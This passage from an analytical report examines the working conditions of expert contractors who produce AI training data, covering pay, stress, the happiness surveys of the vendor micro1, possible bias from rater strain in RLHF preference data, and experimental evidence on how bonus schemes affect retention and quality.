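These financial figures are weak evidence about a chemist who earns $90 an hour. Even the contractors in the survey had a median rate of only $20.50, and just 21 of them gave a usable figure. The answers about suspensions and unclear standards are more relevant, because experts describe the same problems.

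The CWA tested the questions on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then posted the survey on social media and shared it through worker networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to answer, and the CWA has an interest in the result because it wants to organise these workers. Others may not have answered because they feared breaking a confidentiality agreement.

Academic studies can have a similar sampling problem. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), a study of the social and environmental costs of AI data, surveyed Kenyan data workers through a messaging channel that a workers' collective had set up.

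A few of the CWA's interviewees had advanced qualifications. One worker with a PhD had joined when the company was looking for biologists, but now did the same tasks as people without degrees. A business specialist on Outlier had answers marked down by reviewers who didn't know the subject. Managers advised doing more tasks to raise the average score instead of appealing.

The closest academic evidence on experts is the DiPLab and Reversing.Works investigation of Outlier, whose interviewees were mostly graduates.

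### Long sprints and little sleep

Journalists have described experts' working hours in more detail than researchers have. Several workers Dzieza interviewed for The Verge and New York Magazine told him about long sprints before a deadline. One, who had helped produce the files of a fictional company, recalled several 16-hour days.

Contractors can formally choose their hours, but tasks appear without warning and run out quickly, which leaves them little real choice. Mimi, the screenwriter and single mother, said she started work when tasks arrived at seven in the evening and tried to fit in as many hours as possible before bed. She said the stress had made her scream at her son over something he couldn't find for school. On Slack, one colleague asked how long the tasks would last and another whether it was safe to go to sleep. When nobody answered, they exchanged tips on staying awake.

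Chris, the television writer, saw people disappear from a project after they admitted going over the target time. He started switching off the time-tracking software while he read instructions, and worked unpaid whenever a task took too long. This lowered his effective hourly rate and made the target look more realistic than it was.

He also resented the way managers treated experienced professionals. He said that when people asked for guidance, a manager might reply with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment." A lawyer complained of 6 a.m. messages and the fear that anyone slow to respond would lose their place.

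Losing access can be distressing too. A Texan with a master's degree in divinity logged in to DataAnnotation one morning and found that he had no tasks and the support button no longer worked. He worried about paying his bills and caring for his sick dog, and became depressed.

Dzieza did enough interviews to show that these problems recur across professions and vendors, but the interviews can't show what share of experts lose sleep.

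### Disturbing material and legal claims

The evidence of psychological harm is strongest for content moderators. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), by the German development agency GIZ, draws on existing research and consultations in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. It links repeated exposure to violent or abusive material to anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. GIZ also found that confidentiality agreements routinely prevent workers from reporting harm.

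*Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) says far less is known about freelancers who do similar tasks. Their exposure to sensitive work may be growing because, according to *Locating Risk* (2025), people increasingly get this work as software takes over routine annotation. Examples include labelling accounts of trauma and imitating harmful users to test a model.

In the CWA survey, 70 per cent of workers said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could refuse or move to another project, but 11 per cent said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. One Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying and animals being tortured feared there would be no other work if they refused such tasks.

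Experts can encounter distressing material even on projects unrelated to safety. In *I Work in Hollywood*, an annotator describes grading chatbot replies to people who asked whether their feelings were justified or whether they were lovable. The annotator wondered whether these people knew they had agreed to share such private messages as training data.

Clients can remove some of this material in advance. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of preference ratings, filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses before annotators saw them. Clients can't do this when they want a model to learn how to respond to abuse or a suicidal user, because someone has to judge the responses.

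A lawsuit filed against Mercor in December 2025 alleges that a worker learned only after accepting a project that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts. According to the suit, he risked losing access to the platform if he withdrew, and so had to "choose between being paid and being humiliated". The suit is one of several that accuse Mercor of misclassifying workers as contractors. Employees can normally claim workers' compensation for injuries at work, including psychological injuries in some states, but contractors have no such insurance.

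### Training a possible replacement

Just over half of the CWA's respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs. One of them, an analyst at Mercor, was teaching a model to make hiring decisions and felt the work was helping to eliminate recruiters' jobs. Others disagreed, including a senior rater who thought AI could never replace her skills.

Some experts work on systems they blame for ending their careers. An award-winning documentary-maker told Mimi he felt he was "being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave". Lindsay, the graphic designer, had lost 85 per cent of her usual work within a year. She said she hated generative AI but had to pay her rent.

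Nobody seems to have measured whether this unease makes experts quit. Those who feel it most may also be least able to leave, because AI has already reduced demand for their other work.

### What experts value about the work

Flexibility matters most to people who can't easily take an ordinary job. In the CWA survey, 34 per cent of respondents reported a disability, and interviewees said remote work let them earn an income despite poor health or caring responsibilities. A mother in Pennsylvania who couldn't afford childcare worked while her daughter played and napped. Workers also made friends online. Many wanted to stay in their jobs if the pay and conditions improved.

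AI training work can pay experts far more than their alternatives. Futurism describes a woman with an Ivy League PhD who was living with her sister and relying on food stamps. She applied for a Mercor role at $55 an hour, much more than she earned as a cashier and substitute teacher.

Experts also enjoy some of the work, as Katya did on her first project. People who joined Mercor early generally told Dzieza that it had treated them well, paying more than other platforms and letting them take questions to a human supervisor. Former managers at data companies said vendors often begin this way, then let conditions worsen as they compete for large contracts. Experts' opinions of a vendor may therefore depend on when they joined.

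### Outside ratings of vendors

Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, rates platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Its *Cloudwork Report 2025* (2025) covers 16 platforms, from freelance marketplaces to annotation services, and reports improvements and persistent gaps. Fairwork (2025) separately assessed Appen, a large annotation company, using research in the Philippines, and listed changes Appen had made.

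Such ratings assess a company's practices, so they can identify an unfair contract even if workers are afraid to complain. They can't show how a particular expert feels, and a company may not apply a good policy to every project.

Some practices that Fairwork's principles cover could directly reduce annotators' stress. The vendor Translated, which supplied some of the ratings for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, limits new sign-ups and matches annotators with jobs, so they spend less unpaid time looking for work. It also lets them appeal against bad reviews. This account comes from the developers who bought the ratings, not from the annotators.

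### micro1's happiness index and support programme

micro1 is unusual in saying that it measures experts' happiness and rewards managers for it. Its project leads regularly hand out "Are You Happy" forms, on which experts answer a series of questions on a scale from 1 to 5 and can add comments. micro1 combines the answers into an overall Happiness Index. An AI model also analyses them together with experts' profiles, to improve how the company runs projects and matches people to roles.

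According to micro1's *Expert support program*, the index directly affects how the company evaluates and rewards project leads. This could give a lead a reason to answer questions promptly or warn people before a project ends. But a lead may get low scores because the client cut the budget, and a well-paid project may score highly even if its lead does a poor job.

The company also promises that experts can decline a project without harming their future chances. Without that promise, someone who turns down unsuitable work may worry that no more will come. The promise doesn't cover an expert who accepts a project and wants to leave halfway through, as the worker in the Mercor lawsuit did. But micro1 also promises to put expectations in writing before the work starts, which should make surprises partway through less likely.

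The programme includes several other forms of support:

- An independent company runs a confidential hotline in 113 languages, which experts can use from their first offer.
- After 100 hours of work, experts get wellbeing courses and an AI coach that can pass them on to a person.
- Current and former experts can apply for emergency grants, though the number each month is limited.
- A quarterly "rest credit" pays experts a cash bonus of about 1 per cent, with a minimum of $75, if they earned money in at least four payout periods that quarter.

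Some of this help may arrive late. An expert who works 60 hours a month needs just over seven weeks to qualify for wellbeing support, and a short project could end before then. micro1 reviews grant applications at the start of the following month and replies to successful applicants by the 15th, so someone with an urgent medical bill could wait six weeks.

The rest credit is also small. If the 1 per cent applies to quarterly earnings, a chemist who works 20 hours a week at $90 an hour would receive $234, which would cover about two and a half hours off. Since micro1 pays twice a month, she could take roughly a month off during the quarter and still qualify.

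micro1 has published neither the wording of its questions nor any scores. It also doesn't say how many experts answer, how it calculates the index or how much of a lead's reward depends on it. Dylan (2026), in *The Secret to High-Quality Training Data is Happy Humans*, gives a project lead's view. One of Dylan's projects ranked among the happiest at the company, and some experts had told him that micro1 was the best place they had ever worked or had turned down other opportunities to stay. A ranking shows only that a project did better than others at the same company, and a lead is more likely to hear praise than complaints.

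### Why happiness scores could be too high

The index would make experts' experience look better than it is if it left out those who had already quit. Fear could also raise the scores, because the person who hands out the form supervises the work, and micro1 must be able to link answers to individuals to analyse them with their profiles. Even if the company never penalises a low score, an expert who depends on her next project may not want to risk giving one.

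Suppose a project has 100 experts. If they all answered honestly, 70 would give a score of 4 and 30 would give a 2, for an average of 3.4. If half of the unhappy experts give a 4 to be safe, the average rises to 3.7. If 10 of the other 15 don't return the form, the average reaches 3.9, although nobody has become happier.

Leads could also influence the result by handing out forms just after payday or by removing people who complain. There is no evidence that micro1's leads do either, but linking their rewards to the score gives them a reason to.

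The company could reduce these risks by having an outside firm run the survey, as it already does with the hotline, and by hiding individual answers from leads and from the system that matches people to roles. It could also survey experts a month after they leave and publish the response rate with the scores.

### Does strain affect the data?

Dylan writes that micro1 believes happier experts produce better work, but offers no data. There is some evidence that pressure can make the work worse. As the retail specialist's time targets shrank, she turned off the monitoring software, asked chatbots to help her write questions, and then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Vendors forbid using chatbots this way because laboratories are paying for human expertise.

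General raters describe similar pressure. In the CWA survey, 69 per cent of respondents had to meet estimated times for each task, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. A rater at GlobalLogic said managers had told him to ask Google's Gemini model about unfamiliar subjects instead of spending time on his own research. Better conditions might improve the work as well as workers' lives, just as the Indian factory workers made fewer mistakes when they were paid earlier.

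Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that strain could change which answers raters prefer, even when they follow the instructions carefully.

Suppose raters compare two replies to a user whose mother has just died. One reply comforts her at length, and the other comforts her briefly before suggesting where to find help. In normal circumstances, raters choose each reply half the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect raters under sustained strain to favour the longer comfort. If strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose it, and a fifth of all ratings come from strained raters, the share who prefer it becomes

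0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53.

Collecting more ratings would not remove the extra three points, because the errors all go in the same direction. Checking whether raters agree might not reveal the problem either, since people working to the same deadlines may make the same errors.

Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If N raters work in groups of n, and the correlation between ratings within a group is ρ, they provide as much information as

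N ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent raters. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, that is only about 48.

The second model, which learns to predict the ratings, would then score the longer comforting reply about 0.12 points higher than the other reply, because ln(0.53 ÷ 0.47) ≈ 0.12. Further training makes high-scoring replies more likely but penalizes moving too far from the original model. With a penalty of strength λ, the odds of the longer reply over the other grow by a factor of e^(0.12 ÷ λ). That factor is about 1.13 when λ is 1 but 3.3 when λ is 0.1, so a weak penalty could turn a small bias into a large one.

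Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that there is little direct evidence from preference rating. They also point out that a company may deliberately train its model to be warm, so a comforting chatbot doesn't show that its raters were distressed. Nobody has measured the correlation between raters who share working conditions.

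The effect probably also depends on the task. Rating the reply to a grieving user takes a lot of judgement, whereas a lawyer's mood doesn't change whether a buyer may withdraw from a purchase. A tired lawyer might still overlook the exception in the contract, but that is an ordinary mistake a reviewer could catch.

Vendors have the records needed to test the idea, including who rated what and when. They could show raters some of the same pairs early and late in a long session and see whether the raters' choices drift in one direction. They could also give randomly chosen raters more breaks, then compare them with other raters on their ratings and on how many accept the next project.

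## Short-term bonuses compared with lasting improvements

A vendor that pays for breaks or training spends the money whether or not anyone stays because of it. It pays most bonuses only after an expert has done something specific, such as finishing 20 tasks or working until the end of the month. That makes bonuses tempting when a project falls behind schedule. micro1 warns that bonuses can backfire, though it writes that people in the industry often see them as a good way to get annotators to put a project first, even at weekends.

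### Five kinds of bonus

The condition attached to a bonus determines what an expert will do to earn it, and what she can neglect in the meantime.

| Bonus | What the expert must do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-on | join, or finish onboarding | she leaves once she has the money |
| Milestone | complete a set amount of work or stay until a set date | she rushes, or quits just afterwards |
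| Hours target | work a minimum number of hours a week | she stretches out her tasks |
| Quality | reach a certain score or pass a review | she works only as carefully as the score requires |
| Surprise | nothing, since she doesn't know about it | she comes to expect the next one |

micro1 gives an example of a milestone bonus with tiers. An annotator earns an extra $5 for each of the first 10 tasks in a set period and an extra $15 for each one after that, up to 20. The first ten tasks add $50 to her pay and the next ten add $150, so she has a strong reason to hurry through the second batch. Some annotators may work 18 hours a day to reach the top tier, micro1 warns, and make more mistakes because they are exhausted. Its own quarterly "rest credit" is gentler, since it doesn't depend on the number of tasks.

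Outlier offers bonuses called missions. EBIT's *Mission / Incentive*, a help page for contributors, mentions a dial that shows their progress, and one of its listed questions is why completed tasks don't appear on the dial.

Mercor suggests hours-target bonuses in its guide for clients to get a minimum amount of work each week, though it notes they can be less cost-efficient. According to micro1, time-based bonuses may make annotators and reviewers work more slowly. For example, a chemist who is an hour short of her target on Friday could reach it by taking longer over her last rubric.

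Mercor also suggests paying more per task for better work, but expects annotators to dispute the ratings. On Outlier, people who consistently do good work can join the Oracle programme. Scale AI's *Our commitment to contributors* says that members get priority projects and better support. Unlike cash, these rewards benefit only people who keep working on the platform.

No large vendor seems to advertise sign-on or surprise bonuses for experts.

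### Milestones and rising pay

The best evidence for milestone bonuses comes from low-paid online task workers. In *Scaling-Up the Crowd*, Difallah, Catasta and colleagues (2014) asked people on Mechanical Turk to match product names, identify butterflies or find companies' phone numbers. Each batch had 50 workers and took about 12 to 26 minutes.

The researchers tried spreading a bonus budget evenly over the tasks, paying more at the start, paying more towards the end, and paying lump sums at milestones. For every type of task, milestone bonuses led more people to finish the batch than any other method, and spreading the budget evenly did badly. Paying more at the start, which most resembles a sign-on bonus, beat even and rising payments on the butterfly task, where people first had to learn the species. It might also suit a project with a lot to learn at the beginning.

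In a second experiment, Difallah and colleagues had workers correct English essays. They compared flat rates of 20 and 34 cents an essay with a rate of 20 cents plus bonuses of 20, 40 and 80 cents after the third, sixth and tenth essays.

| Essays corrected | 20 cents plus milestones | Flat 20 cents | Flat 34 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.20 | $1.00 | $1.70 |
| 10 | $3.40 | $2.00 | $3.40 |

Over five runs, the batches with milestones took a third less time than those at a flat 20 cents. The 34-cent batches were faster still because they attracted more workers, but they cost $10.20 each, compared with about $8.40 for the milestone batches. The buyer saved money because many workers stopped before reaching every milestone.

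These workers only had to stay for one batch. *Daily Turking* (Turner, Eberz and Martinovic, 2021) asked 187 Mechanical Turk workers to do a four-minute task on their phones every day for 31 days. After an initial $1, one group earned 88 cents a day, another earned $1.13, and a third started at 40 cents and earned 5 cents more each time, up to $1.85.

Someone who completed all 31 daily tasks would earn about $35 on either the rising scheme or the higher flat rate of $1.13. But after 11 tasks, the rising scheme had paid only $7.25, compared with $12.30 on the higher flat rate. Significantly more people on the rising scheme completed all 31 tasks, though the average number of tasks completed did not clearly differ. People on the higher flat rate did no better than those on 88 cents.

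Rising pay did worse in an experiment by Difallah and colleagues, who suspect that people felt underpaid early on. Turner and colleagues paid well above the site's usual rate, and their app showed people how much they could still earn. Only 44 people were on their rising scheme, so its advantage may be smaller than it looks.

With milestone bonuses and rising pay, workers give up more money if they leave early. Both arrangements are risky for experts because a client can cancel a project just before they reach the better-paid part.

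### When a quality bonus improves the work

An expert working towards a milestone may earn as much for careless work as for careful work, unless a reviewer rejects it. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues tested bonuses that depend on quality. They inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article and paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to look for mistakes. Some workers could earn another $1 if they found at least 75 per cent of the mistakes that other workers found.

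These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those with no bonus. A group that received the extra $1 unconditionally improved just as much, but cost $1.50 per person instead of 97 cents.

Ho and colleagues then varied the terms of the bonus. Offering only 5 cents made little or no difference. Requiring workers to find 100 per cent of the mistakes did not clearly help either, perhaps because some people gave up. Workers who had to find "at least 5" mistakes found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25 per cent of what others found, although the two targets were practically the same. Workers with the "at least 5" target read just as far through the article, so they had not stopped at five. Those with the percentage target may have thought they needed to find more.

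Quality bonuses also helped people spot differences between images, but did not clearly improve their transcriptions of handwriting or heavily accented speech. People who spent longer on the proofreading and image tasks did better, while extra time made no clear difference to the transcriptions. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest running a small trial at fixed pay to see whether people who take longer produce better work. A bonus might help a lawyer find an exception she missed, because she can reread the contract, but it won't help a chemist answer a question beyond her training.

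In the first experiment, some workers also learned that they would get their 50 cents as long as they found at least one mistake. Among workers who weren't offered a bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it, probably because they no longer feared rejection. When there was a quality bonus, the guarantee made no significant difference. A vendor might therefore be able to guarantee experts' basic pay without getting worse work, as long as it also offered a bonus for quality.

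Quality bonuses can also change who accepts the work. Shin, Ok and colleagues (2018), in *On the Posted Pricing in Crowdsourcing*, assume that a worker accepts a job if

p + q × r ≥ c,

where p is the base pay, q the full bonus, r the quality of her work on a scale from 0 to 1, and c the least she would work for.

Suppose a careful lawyer (r = 0.9) wants at least $110 per rubric and a careless one (r = 0.3) wants at least $80. Both would accept a flat $110. With a base of $60 and a bonus of up to $60, the careful lawyer can expect $114 and the careless one only $78, so only the careful one accepts. If the vendor could tell them apart beforehand, it could offer the careful lawyer $110 and skip the bonus. Shin and colleagues prove that bonuses matter a great deal when every worker gets the same offer, but add little when the buyer can set a separate price for each. For the bonus to work in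 practice, the lawyers would also have to know how good they are and trust the vendor's scoring.

### Checking a sample of the work

Reviewing every item is expensive, so a vendor may base the bonus on a sample. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that pays every annotator a base wage and adds a bonus for doing well enough on n checked items. The company can't see how hard an annotator works. She decides how careful to be by weighing her chance of earning the bonus against the effort.

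Checking more of an annotator's items can make her less careful if the pass mark stays the same, because she is less likely to fail through bad luck. In an invented example, the bonus is $100 and she must get 80 per cent of the checked items right.

| Items checked | Chance of the bonus if she is right 90 per cent of the time | Chance if she is right 85 per cent of the time | Average loss from being less careful |
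|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93 per cent | 82 per cent | $11 |
| 100 | 99.9 per cent | 93 per cent | $7 |

If being less careful saves an annotator effort she values at $9, she will stay careful when the company checks 10 items but not when it checks 100.

To prevent this, the company has to raise the pass mark towards the accuracy it wants as it checks more items. Annotators will then work close to the pass mark, so luck will still affect whether they pass. Liu and colleagues prove that when annotators adjust their effort, the variance of the pass-or-fail result falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of items checked. Checking four times as many items therefore reduces the variance by only a little more than half. If effort were fixed, the variance would fall exponentially with the number of checks.

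The checked items, or golden questions, should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of golden questions with 90 annotators on Prolific. Some were ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers in which one was clearly better, and others told people which option to select. The ordinary comparisons were better at separating accurate annotators from inaccurate ones. The experiment did not test whether a bonus made people more careful or kept them longer.

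Sampling is harder with expert work because there are fewer items to check. If a lawyer writes five rubrics a month and needs four good ones to earn the bonus, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being good, she will miss the bonus about one month in twelve. She may well resent losing the money in a month when she worked as carefully as ever.

### Unexpected raises

An expert can't game a bonus she doesn't know about, but she may work harder in return for it. Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra (2016), in *When 3+1 > 4*, tested this with data-entry workers on oDesk. The workers typed out distorted words for four hours, and the researchers told them there would be no further work. Some were offered $3 an hour and others $4. A third group accepted $3, then heard that the budget was bigger than expected, so they would get $4.

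Among the 230 workers in the analysis, those who got the unexpected raise typed 146 more words correctly than either of the other groups, a difference of 20 per cent. Their lead lasted for the whole job. People who had accepted $4 from the start did no more work than those on $3, although both rates were generous for workers whose median pay in earlier jobs was about $1.50.

The surprise raise from $3 to $4 therefore produced more work than offering $4 from the start, at the same cost. Compared with paying $3, it raised cost by 33 per cent and output by 20 per cent, so each word cost about 11 per cent more.

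Other experiments have had mixed results. Gilchrist and colleagues mention a tree-planting firm where an unexpected one-day gift raised productivity. They also mention a study that found an effect only among workers who thought their original pay was unfairly low. Several experiments with students found little or no effect. In Ho and colleagues' image task, people who accepted 50 cents and then learned of an extra $1 did no better than people who were offered $1.50. The task took only about nine minutes, which may have been too short to show a difference. *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, another field experiment, also found little response to unexpected raises or cuts.

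These results concern how hard people worked, not whether they stayed. An expert can't decide to stay for a bonus she doesn't expect, though she may think better of the vendor after getting it. Gilchrist and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off if a bonus comes at the same time every year. Experts might then see a year without one as a pay cut.

### An attendance bonus that backfired

A bonus can also change how people see their obligations. For *When Bonuses Backfire*, Alfitian, Sliwka and Vogelsang (2023) worked with a German supermarket chain that wanted to reduce absence among its apprentices. They studied 346 apprentices in 232 shops, and randomly assigned the shops to different policies for a year. One group earned €60 for every three months without a day of unplanned absence, up to €240. A smaller group earned extra holiday instead, and a control group had no attendance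 bonus.

The cash bonus increased absence by about 50 per cent, or more than five days per apprentice over the year. Most of the increase came from the newest apprentices, and absence remained higher after the bonus ended. The results for extra holiday were inconclusive.

Alfitian and colleagues think the bonus made absence seem more acceptable. In a survey afterwards, apprentices who had been offered cash felt less guilty about missing work when they weren't ill, and less bound by their contracts to come in every day. New recruits would be more likely to take the bonus this way because they were still learning what the company expected. Fewer than a third of the apprentices answered the survey, so it is weaker evidence than the attendance records.

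The design of the bonus may also have increased absence. Someone who missed one day had already lost credit for that month, so the bonus gave them no reason to hurry back. The apprentices who were offered cash did take more days off within a month, but not clearly on more occasions. However, the bonus's design can't explain why absence stayed high after the scheme ended.

The apprentices received sick pay, whereas an annotator who takes a day off normally earns nothing. Attendance bonuses have worked elsewhere, including among teachers in India, whose absence rate had been about 35 per cent. The German result is most relevant to vendors that offer new experts a bonus for something they would have done anyway. An expert who hears in her first week that she will get $50 for answering reviewers' comments may conclude that most people ignore the comments.

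### A raise and a bonus over three months

In this invented example, 100 experts start a project, each working 60 hours a month, and 25 per cent leave each month. If the vendor raised pay by $5 an hour, the monthly leaving rate would fall to 15 per cent. If it instead promised $600 to everyone still there after two months, only 10 per cent would leave in each of those months, but 40 per cent of those who remained would leave in the third, once they had the money.

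| | No change | $5 raise | $600 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining after one month | 75 | 85 | 90 |
| Remaining after two months | 56 | 72 | 81 |
| Remaining after three months | 42 | 61 | 49 |
| Cost over three months, per starter | – | $772 | $486 |

The raise costs $300 a month for each person who begins that month, and the bonus costs $600 for each of the 81 people who collect it.

If the project ends after two months, the bonus is better. It keeps nine more people than the raise and costs $486 per starter, compared with $555 for the raise. If the vendor needs the team for longer, the raise keeps 12 more people than the bonus at the end of the third month, but costs more.

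Another way to compare them is to divide the cost by the number of people who would otherwise have left.

| Cost per additional expert kept | $5 raise | $600 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| After two months | about $3,500 | about $2,000 |
| After three months | about $4,000 | about $7,600 |

If a replacement costs $3,000, the bonus is worth paying for a two-month project. By the end of the third month, neither the bonus nor the raise recovers its cost unless the extra work from people who stayed makes up the difference. The same raise broke even at $3,000 in the earlier formula because that vendor replaced people as soon as they left, while this one waits until the end to replace them.

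The result depends a lot on how many people leave after collecting the bonus. If everyone who had stayed only for the bonus left in the third month, along with the usual 25 per cent of the others, 42 would remain, the same as if the vendor had done nothing. If only 25 per cent of the whole group left, 61 would remain, as many as with the raise and for less money. No study seems to have measured how many experts leave after collecting such a bonus. In the supermarket referral experiment, people did not rush to leave after the five months needed to earn the bonus, so assuming that 40 per cent would leave may be too pessimistic.

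The better choice therefore depends on how long the work lasts. A vendor could extend the effect by offering another $600 every two months, but that would cost as much as the raise for someone who stays, and experts would still have a reason to leave after each payment.

### When a vendor should choose a bonus

Vendors often don't know how long a project will last, and they can end a bonus more easily than they can lower an hourly rate. If Mercor had paid a lower rate on Musen with a temporary bonus on top, the drop to $16 an hour on Nova might have caused less anger.

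A bonus is also useful when a client has a firm deadline. If a laboratory needs 500 chemistry questions by the end of the month, a departure in the last week is much more damaging than one the week after. The vendor could offer the bonus only to people whose skills are hard to replace, and make part of it depend on review results to discourage rushing. Capping the number of tasks that count towards the bonus would give experts less reason to work 18-hour days.

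But the same uncertainty that makes bonuses attractive to the vendor makes them worth less to the expert. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the client will cancel before she reaches the milestone, a $600 bonus is worth at most $420 to her. She may also have turned down other work to earn it. The vendor could promise to prorate the bonus if the project ends early, so that an expert who worked one of the two months would get $300.

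### What else the money could pay for

The bonus in the example costs $48,600 for 100 starters. For $45,000, the vendor could instead pay each of them for five hours of training at $90 an hour. Some of that money would go to people who leave in the first week and would not have received the bonus. But paid training would raise everyone's effective hourly rate and make it easier for people with little savings to start.

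Other improvements cost less. A vendor can tell experts as soon as a client pauses a project, explain how reviewers score the work, and pay on the promised date. Turner and colleagues sent workers reminders at 9 a.m. and 7 p.m., and submissions jumped within ten minutes of each. Some workers might have done the task later anyway. Only 22 had signed up without turning on notifications, which is too few for a useful comparison. An accurate message about when tasks will arrive might be more useful to experts than a reminder.

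*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) surveyed online workers about studies that run over several sessions. Its recommendations include communicating with workers, giving feedback, paying in instalments and considering bonuses. *CrowdCOOP* tested a more predictable pay scheme, in which online workers shared the risk of unpaid tasks and all earned the same hourly wage. They worked as effectively and efficiently as people paid by the piece.

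Scale AI has made several lasting changes to Outlier. Contributors can choose a back-up project and take skill tests to qualify for others, which should help when their main project runs out of tasks. The company says it has quadrupled its support team and tested a way for contributors to request more explanation of a reviewer's comments. There seems to be no public evidence on whether contributors now stay longer.

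The evidence for lasting improvements is no stronger than the evidence for bonuses. Few experiments on prompt pay or better information have followed people for months, and none seems to have compared these improvements with a bonus of the same cost. The main advantage of lasting improvements is that they remove reasons for leaving that remain after a bonus is paid. They also make a bonus more credible. An expert still waiting for last month's wages has little reason to work towards $600 that the same company promises to pay her in two months.
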